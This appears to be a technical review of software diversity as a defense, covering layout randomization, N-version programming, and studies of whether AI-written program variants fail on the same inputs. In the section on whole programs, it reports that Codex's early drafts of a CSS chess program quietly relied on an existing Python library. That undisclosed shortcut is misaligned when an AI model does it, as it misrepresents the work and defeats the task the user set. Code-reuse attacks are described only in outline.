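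The attack may be less general than these successes suggest. Keener (2015), in *Evaluating the Generality and Limits of Blind Return-Oriented Programming Attacks*, surveyed Linux network services and found that most did not appear vulnerable. Some lacked the necessary gadgets, and others picked a new layout after a crash. One gadget needed for the basic version of the attack appeared in fewer than 20 percent of the binaries. The gadgets also varied with the program's version and how it was built, so only some builds of the Redis database had everything the basic attack needed. Differences between binaries can therefore still hinder an attacker who can probe them.

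Response times can leak information too. *ε-Indistinguishability In Moving Target Defense* (2026) cites a 2014 experiment in which timing measurements alone identified up to 60 percent of the diversified functions in libc. A multicompiler can disguise timing by adding random memory reads, but this can make programs up to eight times slower, according to *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks*.

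### Changing the layout before the leak is used

Re-randomization helps far more against leaks than against guesses, because leaked information must still be correct when the attacker uses it. Suppose the server in Bittau and colleagues' attack picks a new layout after every crash. The attacker may confirm one byte, but the next wrong guess crashes the worker and changes that byte. The attacker must then guess all 28 random bits at once, which takes 2^28 tries on average, or about 268 million, instead of 640. Re-randomizing makes this attack about 420,000 times longer, though it would only double the work of an attacker who was purely guessing. Bittau and colleagues recommended this remedy, but it conflicts with how many servers create new workers, which is by copying a running process along with its layout.

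Snow and colleagues' attack causes no crashes while it reads memory, so the defender would have to change the layout on a timer. A change every five seconds would interrupt the 22.5-second attack but often not the 2.3-second one. Snow and colleagues cite a system that re-randomized parts of a running operating system, which reduced speed by over 10 percent at five-second intervals and nearly 50 percent at one-second intervals.

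Le Goues, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, in *Moving Target Defenses in the Helix Self-Regenerative Architecture*, re-randomized programs more often by using private instruction sets. Their system, Helix, scrambled a program's instructions with a random key and changed the key every 100 milliseconds. Programs ran 14 percent slower on average, almost entirely because of the virtual machine that unscrambled the instructions. An earlier attack on such keys sent a probe about every 20 milliseconds, so Helix would have changed the key after about five probes. In the researchers' model, changing the key after every 4 probes instead of every 100 altered the attacker's chance of success by six orders of magnitude.

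An attacker with many machines can send probes in parallel, and a server can't easily tell a probe from an ordinary request. Le Goues and colleagues therefore wanted to change the key each time the program read from the network. *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP* (Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) still listed how to choose the interval between re-randomizations among the questions that researchers had not studied in depth.

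### Running variants side by side

Randomization fails once the attacker learns the secret layout or key. *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) proposes a defense that needs no secret. A monitor compares the behavior of two or more variants running side by side on the same input. An attacker who knows exactly how each variant works still has to take over all of them with that one input. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) describes a version with two variants whose stacks grow in opposite directions. An overflow that reaches the return address in one variant overwrites something else in the other, so the two behave differently and the monitor can stop them. *Security through Redundant Data Diversity* (Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues) extends the approach to attacks that corrupt a program's data.

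Running three variants takes roughly three times the processing power of running one, and the service also responds more slowly. *Bunshin* (2017) describes the total slowdown as the slowest variant's slowdown plus the time spent synchronizing the variants. If three variants run 5, 8 and 30 percent slower than the original and synchronization adds 10 percent, the service runs 40 percent slower. In *DMON* (2019), Voulimeneas, Parzefall and colleagues ran their variants on separate machines with different types of processor, and named performance as a major challenge.

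Harmless differences between variants can also set off the alarm. Two copies may read the clock at different moments, draw different random numbers or handle simultaneous requests in a different order, so the monitor has to give every variant the same values and keep their actions in the same order. Even if only one request in a million still caused a harmless difference, a service handling 100 requests a second would have about nine false alarms a day. Separately written programs would probably cause many more, because two correct programs can word an error message differently or return a list in a different order.

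*Divergent Multi-Version Execution (DME)* (2026) warns that the monitor may also miss a fault that affects every copy if their outward behavior still matches. It proposes comparing the path each copy takes through its instructions, mainly to catch accidental faults in safety-critical devices. This comparison would not have helped against React2Shell, because copies that differed only in layout would all have run the attacker's command and the monitor would have detected no difference.

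### Attacks that do not depend on the layout

Many other attacks would get past layout randomization in the same way. If a program doesn't check whether a user may open a file, that check is missing in every layout. An attacker with a stolen password doesn't need to know any memory addresses either, and every variant has to accept valid passwords so that the real user can log in.

In an injection attack, the attacker sends text that the program passes on as a command, for example to a database or a web browser. Moving the program in memory doesn't change the language of those commands. Le Goues and colleagues used a different kind of randomization against malicious scripts in web pages. The server gives the page's formatting tags random names, so the browser can recognize text from an untrusted user and restrict what it does. Randomization can stop an injection attack if it changes something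 the attacker has to write correctly.

ASLR doesn't prevent patch diffing, because the files on disk are the same for everyone. A multicompiler can make patch diffing harder by also changing parts of the program that the security fix didn't touch.

Researchers have usually tested diversity against the attacks it suits best. Larsen and colleagues found in their survey that researchers evaluated it by counting possible variants, counting surviving gadgets, arguing from the design or trying existing exploits. All the evaluations assumed that the attacker could not find out how the program had been randomized, and the attacks by Snow and colleagues and by Bittau and colleagues broke that assumption. Counting variants can also mislead, because a program with thousands of functions might have an enormous number of possible variants in theory even if a given transformation affects only a handful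 of those functions.

### What is in use

Speed largely explains which defenses spread. In the survey's figures, ASLR slowed programs by about 2 percent on 64-bit machines and 9 percent on 32-bit ones. An early private instruction set slowed a file-transfer server by 33 percent and made the mail server sendmail about 20 times slower. ASLR was the only randomizing defense in wide use in 2014. The survey cites an estimate that a new defense would have to slow programs by less than 5 to 10 percent to be widely adopted.

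ASLR is still widely deployed in 2026, as *LIPPEN* notes, because it requires no changes to program files. It is also still vulnerable to leaks, and AI systems that write exploits may bypass it even sooner than VulnCheck did during the PHP attacks.

Some recent work brings address randomization to platforms that lacked it. A unikernel packs one application and a small operating system into a single program, usually to run in the cloud. Wollman and Hastings (2026), in *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*, found that copies of OSv, a unikernel, had nearly identical memory layouts. They randomized the positions of the application and its stacks, and measured about the same startup time, running time and memory use as before.

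*Defending Buffer Overflows in WebAssembly* (2026) adapts the idea to WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers can run. Its defense adds a random gap in memory around each function call, so that an overflow in one function is less likely to hit its intended target in another. In the published example, the gap is set by six random bits, so it has only 64 possible sizes. If the attacker needs one particular size and can keep trying, the attack would take only 64 tries on average, even with a fresh gap on every call.

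## Producing, checking and maintaining AI-written variants

Reimplementing a program can remove logic flaws that layout randomization leaves in place, and language models have made the new code easy to write. The defender still has to check whether each rewrite does the same job as the original and keep all the rewrites working as the program changes.

### From one function to several

*Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early tool that handles the whole process for small functions. Given a function written in C, the tool prompts OpenAI's GPT-4o to write substitutes in C or Go that behave identically. Each substitute has to compile both by itself and inside the function's original project, and pass that project's tests. A program called alive-tv then tries to prove that the substitute matches the original on every possible input, including those the tests don't cover.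 The tool builds the versions that pass all these checks into the program, with a wrapper that runs them all and stops the program if any of their results differ.

The researchers tried this on 30 functions from six real projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL and the video software FFmpeg. They collected ten C variants and ten Go variants of each function.

| Variants that | C (of 300) | Go (of 300) |
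|---|---|---|
| Compiled alone | 298 | 278 |
| Compiled inside the project | 288 | 229 |
| Passed the project's tests | 248 | 207 |
| Had a proof of equivalence | 97 | 73 |
| Still differed after full optimization | 72 | 21 |

Of the 455 variants that passed the tests, 285 failed at the proof stage. Some were wrong. One rewrite of a function from the encryption library libsodium passed every test but returned about 7 billion instead of 13 trillion for one pair of inputs. But the proof checker, alive-tv, also rejected variants whose instructions it couldn't process, so nobody knows how many of the 285 had real errors. A 2026 model would presumably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did, but the proof checker's limits would remain.

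The compiler's optimizer reduced the 170 equivalent variants to 93 distinct pieces of machine code, so GPT-4o had to write more than six variants for each one that was both equivalent and still distinct after compilation.

The researchers tested the combined functions on three known bugs in the Clang compiler, each of which turned correct source code into faulty machine code. The original function triggered the bug every time, and the variants never did. The wrapper detected the mismatch and stopped the program, which would otherwise have continued with a wrong value. Running time grew in proportion to the number of versions, so a function with two versions took about twice as long as the original.

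These functions were very small, at 2 to 34 lines, and called no other functions. They also had to be free of side effects because the wrapper runs every version, so a payment function with three versions would send three payments.

### Whole programs

By 2026, AI agents were writing entire programs. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Code build a new coding agent from a 926-word specification. The new agent then implemented the same specification.

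Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, attempted a much larger program, a drawing application similar to Adobe Illustrator, with 27 tools and 22 dialogs. Working with Claude Code in the evenings for seven weeks, Hickey produced versions in Rust, Swift, OCaml and Python, and a less complete one for web browsers. Hickey estimates that the work took 120 to 160 hours in total. Hickey also estimates that a single version would take a developer one to two years without AI, but this is a guess because nobody built the program that way.

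The five versions are not fully independent, because each one loads the same 23,000-line specification at startup and builds its menus, panels and much of its behavior from it. A mistake in that file therefore reaches all five. For the color panel, the OCaml version has no code of its own, while the Rust version has about 1,300 lines.

The most detailed cost figures come from *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026), in which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex built 34 chess-playing programs in 17 languages. The person supervising them reported errors and asked for stronger play, but gave no advice about chess or program design. The agents produced at least one working program in every language, even Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. A typical first version cost about $2 to $30 in model use in a mainstream language, and $60 to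 $480 in a harder one. There were exceptions, such as a C++ program that cost $114, and seven programs have no recorded cost.

In the earlier example, 26 variants were enough to make an attack on 100,000 machines unprofitable. At $30 each, they would cost $780 to write, not counting the time of the person supervising the agents or any of the checking.

The chess agents ran their own matches to estimate their programs' playing strength, and overestimated it by 200 to 1,100 Elo points because they played too few games and played them too fast. A player with a 400-point Elo lead wins about ten games in eleven. When Codex had to write a chess program in CSS, a language for styling web pages, its early drafts quietly used an existing Python chess library. For a defender, this shortcut would be worse than weak play, because variants that call the same library share its vulnerabilities no matter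 how different the rest of their code is.

In *What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks*, Luan (2026) reports that agents rebuilt complex programs to near-parity with the originals. Luan works for Factory, which sells coding agents, and the agents wrote their own criteria for completion. Given the chess results, independent criteria would be more convincing.

### The checking problem

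Chess programs are unusually easy to check because the rules are fixed and programmers have published exact counts of the move sequences possible from given positions. A program that omits one kind of move produces the wrong total. Most software has no comparable set of known answers. The defender can compare a variant with the old program, a set of tests or a specification, but each of these checks can miss a security flaw.

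A rewrite proven equivalent to the old program keeps that program's logic bugs. If a web shop's old program lets customers download invoices without checking whose they are, an equivalent rewrite will also send out other people's invoices. All 170 of the equivalent variants from Galápagos must likewise have kept any logic bugs in the originals, so for security purposes they are closer to layout randomization than to a fresh implementation.

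Tests leave variants more freedom to differ. If every test has a customer downloading their own invoice, a variant will pass whether or not it checks ownership. An attacker's request for someone else's invoice then works on only some machines, which is the kind of diversity the defender wants. But the same freedom allows a variant to crash on an empty invoice, or to accept a file name that leads outside the invoice folder, even if the original did neither.

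More tests help only if they check for the correct behavior. A test that fails when one user can download another's invoice would remove that flaw from every variant, which is better than relying on diversity. But developers often produce tests by recording what the old program does. A test that recorded the old program allowing such a download would force every variant to allow it too.

Generating variants from a specification can avoid the old program's mistakes, but every variant inherits the specification's own mistakes. If the specification allows any signed-in customer to download any invoice, every correct implementation will have that flaw. The specification may also omit any rule about who can download invoices. *Djinnlang* (2026), which proposes a specification language that a model turns into code, points out that even languages designed for proving programs correct don't force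 a specification to be complete. It cites Dodds's argument that most systems have only partial specifications that contradict one another. Ron and colleagues traced many of the coincident failures in their 2026 experiment to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Comparing the variants can reveal what a specification left out. In Hickey's drawing program, turning a color's saturation down to zero makes it gray. When a user did this to green and then turned the saturation back up, the OCaml and Swift versions restored the green, but the Python and Rust versions produced red because they had reset the hue. Hickey noticed the difference within the first hour of testing the panel by hand and changed the specification to require every version to remember the hue.

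In Hickey's experience, a second version reveals most of the gaps, a third reveals a few subtler ones, and further versions mainly confirm earlier repairs. But comparing versions doesn't reveal a problem they all share. If all of them had reset the hue, Hickey would have had to spot the problem some other way.

A defender could also combine these checks by requiring a variant to match the old program's behavior on ordinary requests and refuse all others. A React variant that met this requirement might well have rejected the React2Shell request. But someone would first have had to define an ordinary request precisely, and people who could do that might have avoided the flaw.

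### What makes a model's programs differ

Even correct rewrites are of little use if they are all alike. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) measured how many different algorithms models produce for the same problem. They asked 24 models for 50 solutions to each of 1,000 programming-contest problems and compared the correct ones with human contestants' solutions.

Their measure, the Vendi score, is roughly the number of different approaches in a collection of programs. An AI model trained for the purpose rates the similarity of every pair, and the ratings go into a square table. Dividing the table by the number of programs gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on add up to 1. Each eigenvalue is the share of the collection that one independent pattern accounts for. The score is

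exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

If all 50 programs are the same, the score is 1. If 25 use one algorithm and 25 use a completely different one, it is 2. If the split is 45 to 5, it is only about 1.4, because the second algorithm is rare.

The human solutions scored 14.27 on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model with the most varied solutions, scored 4.84, even though it supplied almost twice as many solutions per problem as the human pool.

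Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often, helped a little. An increase from 0.2 to 0.8 added about one point to the score. A further increase to 1.2 added another half point, but at 1.2 the weaker models produced fewer correct solutions.

Changing the prompt worked much better. When Jangra and Muresan showed a model its previous solutions and asked for a different one, the score rose by 1 to 6 points, depending on the model. With this prompt, the best model reached 70.5 percent of the human score when 25 correct solutions from each side were compared. Naming an approach that a model didn't usually take raised the share of its solutions using that approach from 15 percent to only 35 percent.

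Good prompting helped more than using many models. Ordinary solutions pooled from all 24 models scored 6.69, while a single model repeatedly asked for something different scored 8.83. Prompting three models this way raised the score to 9.53, at three times the cost. The models tended to use whichever approach was more popular among the human contestants, which may explain why adding models helped so little.

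The programming language also affects how much variants differ. In Galápagos, the Go variants differed more from the original in the processor instructions they used than the C variants did. But the Go variants were more similar to each other, and only 21 of the 73 equivalent ones were distinct after optimization. Switching languages may therefore work better for producing one variant unlike the original than for producing ten unlike each other.

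Models also write code better in some languages than in others. In experiments by Almeida and colleagues, about 66 percent of the Pascal programs for one simple problem failed to compile or failed every test, compared with about 15 percent of those in C, C++ and Java. The chess agents could work in any language because they could run their programs and fix the errors, but they cost more to run when they used unusual languages.

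DivAlgo measures differences in algorithms, but programs with different algorithms can still share mistakes. For example, two programs can find an invoice by completely different methods and both fail to check who owns it. Contest problems also reward clever algorithms, whereas much web server code has only one sensible algorithm and many details that can be implemented incorrectly.

### A different build for every user

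On the forum LessWrong, localdeity, in *localdeity's shortform*, suggested going further and giving each machine its own rewrite. The example was a flaw that lets an attacker crash millions of Teslas at once. An AI model would pick random functions in a car's software, write a specification of each one, and write a new function from the specification. An exploit that worked on some cars would then probably fail on others. (It wouldn't help if the attacker could send official updates, since every car has to accept those.)

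A commenter replied with a cheaper version. Suppose the software has 10,000 functions and a model writes two versions of each. Every user gets a random choice of versions. Recording one choice takes one bit, so the company has to store

10,000 bits = 1,250 bytes per user

1,250 bytes × 1,000,000 users = 1.25 gigabytes

Storing every user's program instead, at a gigabyte each, would take a million gigabytes. The company can avoid this with reproducible builds, where the same source code and tools always produce exactly the same program file. It looks up a user's 10,000 bits and rebuilds that user's copy when needed. The commenter would also save space on the functions by storing only the model's name and random seed and generating the code again. That seems an unnecessary risk, because 20,000 functions of a kilobyte each take up only 20 megabytes.

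The scheme allows 2^10,000 different builds, but that number is a poor measure of security. If one version of one function has a flaw, an exploit for it works against half the users. An attack that needs three such flaws, in three different functions, still works against an eighth of them, or 125,000 people. The large number of builds helps mainly against exploits that depend on where code sits throughout the program.

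Increasing the number of versions of each function to 26 would limit a flaw in one version to about 4 percent of users. The records would grow to only about 6 gigabytes, but the company would have to check 260,000 functions.

localdeity called the proposal a "90% awful idea" because rewriting has to succeed almost every time, or it will cause ordinary crashes. Suppose the pool covers 10,000 functions, the second version of each is a rewrite, and one rewrite in 1,000 has a bug that the tests miss. The pool then contains about ten new bugs, and a user has an even chance of getting each one. The average user gets five, and about one user in 1,000 gets none.

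The commenter saw a bigger problem: tuned models learn from each other's output and so tend to repeat the same assumptions, algorithms and bugs, which "would mostly defeat the point". The DivAlgo results support the claim about algorithms. Hickey concedes something similar about the five drawing programs, and Martyn (2026), replying on a mailing list to news of Hickey's paper, warned that several models may have the same weaknesses. None of this establishes how often different models make the same mistakes.

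### Keeping the variants running

Nobody could test all 2^10,000 builds, but most clashes between functions probably involve only two or three of them. There are about 200 million ways to choose two functions and a version of each. Each of these combinations has a 1/4 chance of appearing in a random build, so the chance that it is still missing after t random builds is (3/4)^t. After 83 builds, the chance that all 200 million have appeared is better than 99 percent. Reaching the same confidence for combinations of three takes 244 builds. Many companies can afford that, but the tests will find a clash only if they use the clashing functions together.

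Crash reports would be as hard to compare as they are with a multicompiler, but the commenter pointed out that the users would in effect be running a huge test. If one faulty version causes a certain crash, every user who reports it must have that version. A harmless version of another function has only a 1 in 2^20 chance of being in all of the first 20 reports. With 10,000 functions, those 20 reports would identify the faulty version about 98 percent of the time. The company would first have to recognize that the reports describe the same crash.

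Security audits take longer in proportion to the number of versions. An auditor who used to read 10,000 functions has to read 20,000 with two versions of each, or 260,000 with 26. Users also can no longer check their copy for tampering by comparing it with a single published fingerprint, because every user has a different file. An auditor needs that user's list of versions to rebuild the copy and compare. An attacker who steals the 1.25 gigabytes of records learns which exploit will work on each user.

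Repairs may require the most continuing work. Hickey found that testing and bug fixing grew in proportion to the number of versions, and that testing by hand took more of the remaining time than writing the specification or the code. When somebody reports a vulnerability in one variant, the defender has to check all the others for it, fix each affected variant, and test each fix. If an agent and a reviewer need two hours per variant, 26 variants take 52 hours.

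If the defender releases fixes one variant at a time, attackers can use patch diffing on the first fix to find the flaw, then look for it in the variants that are still unpatched. Releasing all the fixes together avoids this, but every user then has to wait for the slowest fix to be ready.

A defender who regularly generates new variants has to correct the specification too, or the next batch may bring the flaw back. Software teams have long struggled to keep specifications accurate. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) found specification files for AI agents in over 73,000 public code repositories, nearly all added since 2025. It lists the old complaints that specifications are expensive to write, go out of date as the software changes, and are hard to match to the code that implements them. Nobody yet knows whether specifications written for AI agents will have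 fewer of these problems.

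## Do AI-written programs fail on the same inputs?

An attacker can reuse an exploit unchanged on every variant that contains the same mistake. Eckhardt and Lee's model explains why separately written programs share mistakes, but it can't predict how many they will share. To find out, researchers collect many programs written for one specification and run them on the same inputs.

### Twenty-seven students and a million inputs

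By the mid-1980s, engineers were already relying on pairs of separately written programs. On the Airbus A310, two such programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Engineers justified such designs by assuming that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

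The researchers gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a Pascal program that reads simulated radar data, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

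Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to the 2026 Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?*. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two programs failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be 0.3.

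Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not when numbers have limited precision. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, because the surrounding code differed. The first program also failed on all 37 of the inputs that broke the second.

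The researchers suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Another possibility was that compilers and tests catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. They concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than independence would predict, not that it was useless. Some of the technique's supporters objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing the work inaccurately.

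### The same specification, forty years later

In June 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents. They used 23 models, each running in one of five agent systems, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Each model made one attempt in Python, one in Rust and one in Pascal, for a total of 69. The agents received the original specification and 15 worked examples, but no suggested algorithm. Twelve attempts produced no program to test, five programs crashed, and four gave a wrong answer during the 200-test screening, which left 48 programs.

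Of these, 27 never failed on a million random inputs, a much better record than the students' six out of 27. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently.

The 429 coincidences among the AI programs are 3.7 times the 115 expected if the programs failed independently, compared with about ten times for the students' programs. The lower ratio is misleading because about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences involve one very unreliable AI program, which failed 10,469 times. Without that program, only about 30 coincidences would be expected, and practically all of the 429 would remain.

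In the published counts, eighteen of the 48 programs, including some in each of the three languages, failed on the same 419 inputs, and two others failed together on ten more. Identical failures were only slightly less common between programs from different agent systems. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 55 percent of those from different systems failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65 percent of those from the same system.

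### The circle mistake

Ron and colleagues traced most of the shared failures to one error in geometry. Three of the 15 conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the error recurred in two of those three. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many programs computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

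The two circles can be very different. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost in a line. The smallest circle around them has its center at (5, 0) and a radius of 5. The circumcircle has its center at (5, −12) and a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't.

If no angle of the triangle exceeds 90 degrees, the two circles are identical. Otherwise, the mistake matters only when the permitted radius is between their radii. A program that failed on 419 inputs in a million had a 92 percent chance of passing the 200-test screening.

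Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems generous to the agents in this case, because whether three points fit inside a circle is a clear question with one right answer. A better example of ambiguity is a condition about angles, where the specification left open which of two ways to measure an angle the program should use. The two are mathematically equivalent, but they can give different results when the program compares numbers with limited precision, and programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in borderline cases. Four of the students had made mistakes with the same kind of comparison.

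### What voting gained

The researchers then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and decided each answer by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. 11,844 of the groups (68 percent) had no failures, compared with 56 percent of the single programs.

Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program. The program with 10,469 failures contributes 218 to the average of 387 failures per program. Discarding it would have lowered the average to about 173 without any voting, and screening with 1,000 tests instead of 200 would almost certainly have caught it. Of the 11,844 perfect groups, 10,296 contain at least two programs that never failed, which can always outvote the third. Voting still helps someone who doesn't know which programs are flawless.

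The circle mistake limited how much voting could reduce failures. In 5,406 groups, nearly a third, two members had made this mistake, and those groups failed on all 419 inputs. If failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on about 0.3 inputs per million instead of 131.

The students' programs gained much more from being grouped in threes. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from the 1986 data that a single program failed about 698 times in a million and a group of three about 37 times, a 19-fold improvement, compared with threefold for the AI programs. The AI programs failed less often than the students' individually, but more often in groups of three. The two teams generated their random inputs differently, so the failure rates aren't strictly comparable.

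### Two hundred and twenty-four problems

The launch specification might happen to contain one trap that more than a third of AI programs fall into. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used a much broader set of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. The researchers chose problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for earlier AI programs. They discarded any program that failed one of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem.

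For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. For example, if two programs each fail 4 of 20 tests independently, they should share 4 × 4 / 20 = 0.8 failures on average. On ordinary tests, about 66 percent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, about 72 percent did.

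The average overlap score also rose, from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases, but some of the rise occurred only because most problems had more edge cases than ordinary tests. Two programs with identical failures score 3 with ten tests and about 4.4 with twenty.

Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much of the gain expected from independent failures a majority vote achieves. Suppose a single program gets 80 percent of problems entirely right, and a group of three would get 90 percent right if its members failed independently. If the group actually gets 84 percent right, it has achieved 0.4 of that gain. The table gives their results.

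| What the members had in common | Groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Any mixture (all groups) | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Average reliability rose from 88 percent for single programs to 91 percent for groups of five. The choice of model mattered most. A group drawn from one model achieved only about a quarter of the available gain, and adding two more programs from that model didn't raise that fraction.

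The style of prompt made little difference in Nogueira and colleagues' study, whereas prompting worked better than mixing models in DivAlgo. But DivAlgo counted algorithms, and two different algorithms can easily fail on the same inputs. Its successful prompt also showed a model its own earlier solutions, while the prompt that pushed hardest for variety in Nogueira and colleagues' study only asked for something unconventional.

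The researchers also read about 650 partly correct programs. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, though most had the same underlying fault. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. The same mistake can therefore make two programs fail on different tests. If such a mistake were a vulnerability, an attacker might need only a slightly different input for each variant.

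Individual models also repeated their own mistakes. On another problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time on large inputs, while the strongest models wrote none.

### Choosing models that fail differently

Some pairs of models did much better than average. Groups of three programs written by OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 59% of the available gain, and groups of five achieved 69%. Stronger models' failures generally overlapped less with those of other models, though programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

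Research on tasks other than programming suggests the opposite. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Even models from different companies can make the same mistakes. A Google model and a Writer model, which had no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the benchmark questions that both got wrong.

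A defender could estimate how much models' mistakes overlap before choosing which models to use. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates how similarly 38 models produce text, using only their outputs. Groups of models chosen to be dissimilar on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often than equally capable groups. This test also used benchmark questions, so someone would have to check whether the measure predicts shared mistakes in code.

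### Pairing people with models

Almeida and colleagues tested a different kind of mixture in July 2026. They asked 14 models to solve three contest problems in four languages, and collected thousands of solutions that people had submitted to a contest website before language models were common. They then paired the programs and counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed on the same input.

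This rule suits systems in which either program can act alone. Popov and Strigini (2001), in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, give the example of an industrial plant with two protection channels, either of which can shut it down. The rule suits a web server less well, because when two programs give different answers, the server needs a way to choose which one to send.

The researchers divided the average failure rate of single programs by the average failure rate of pairs. If single programs fail once in 10,000 inputs and failures are independent, pairs fail once in 100 million, so the ratio is 10,000. The table compares some measured ratios with that ideal.

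| Problem and failure rate of single programs | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, one in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, one in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

On both problems, a human program paired with an AI program did best. Whether two AI programs beat two human ones depended on the problem. On a third problem, Factors and Factorials, human pairs reached 2,093 and AI pairs reached 1,206 when single programs failed once in 100,000.

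Results on the 3n+1 problem suggest why mixing helps. A program receives two numbers and has to examine every integer between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, about 43 percent of the human programs failed, compared with about 2.5 percent of the programs from commercial models. The same number of tests put the larger number first, so many people probably assumed the smaller one would always come first. The open models that the researchers ran themselves tended to fail on the same tests as people. The commercial models may have learned in training that the numbers can come in either order, since people have discussed such contest problems online for years.

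On the Factors and Factorials problem, the commercial models' programs had high failure rates on 98 of the 99 tests, while human programs mostly did much better. Almeida and colleagues suspect that details such as the exact output format caused the models' failures.

A defender who already runs a human-written program could keep it as one of the variants at little extra cost. The benefit may be smaller for newer software, because people now write much of their code with help from the same models.

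### Why the largest ratios need caution

Some of the reported ratios are far larger than those in the table. For 3n+1, the ratio is about 11,500 for AI pairs and 1,900 for human pairs when single programs fail on average once in ten million inputs. To study such low failure rates, the researchers removed the least reliable programs step by step. A program that fails even one of 5,000 tests has a failure rate of one in 5,000, so an average of one in ten million means that nearly every program left in the pool passed every test. By then, the whole AI pool would contain about six failed tests and the human pool about four.

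With so few failures, the ratio mostly reflects the size of the pool. Suppose no two flawed programs fail the same test, and the calculation allows a pair to contain the same program twice. Then a pair fails only when it contains one flawed program twice, and the ratio equals the number of programs in the pool. The AI pool for 3n+1 had 11,503 flawless programs and a ratio of about 11,500. For C++ alone, it had 3,848 flawless programs and a ratio of 3,850. If the researchers had collected twice as many flawless programs, the ratio would probably have doubled even if the programs were no more diverse.

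Almeida and colleagues warn that one remaining type of fault can inflate the results at this extreme. They call one ratio, of more than 2.9 million, "deceptive". It came from pairing human programs with open-model programs, which failed often but seldom on the same tests as the human ones. The human program provided almost all of the pair's reliability.

Safety engineers met the same difficulty long before. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that program versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems require.

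### Why the studies sound so different

Ron and colleagues present their results as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, while Nogueira and colleagues conclude that AI programs don't meet the assumption behind the method. Much of the difference comes from what each team measured. The table applies all three teams' measures to the 48 launch programs. Ron and colleagues published the figures in the top row, and the others are calculated from their counts.

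| Measure | Used by | Result for the 48 launch programs |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures, majority of three | Ron and colleagues | From 387 to 131, a threefold improvement |
| Share of the gain that independence would give, majority of three | Nogueira and colleagues | About 0.37 |
| Average failures, pair fails only if both fail | Almeida and colleagues | From 387 to 57, nearly a sevenfold improvement |

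The launch programs did slightly worse than the contest programs, which scored 0.43 on the measure that Nogueira and colleagues used. The same 48 programs look best when a single correct answer is enough, because in a majority vote two wrong programs outvote the one that is right.

The tasks differ too. The launch specification has 15 conditions, and one misunderstanding dominates the results. The 224 contest problems exclude those that most AI programs could solve, which leaves more failures to compare. Almeida and colleagues' three problems are small enough to test almost exhaustively, but a single trap, such as the order of two numbers, can decide the outcome.

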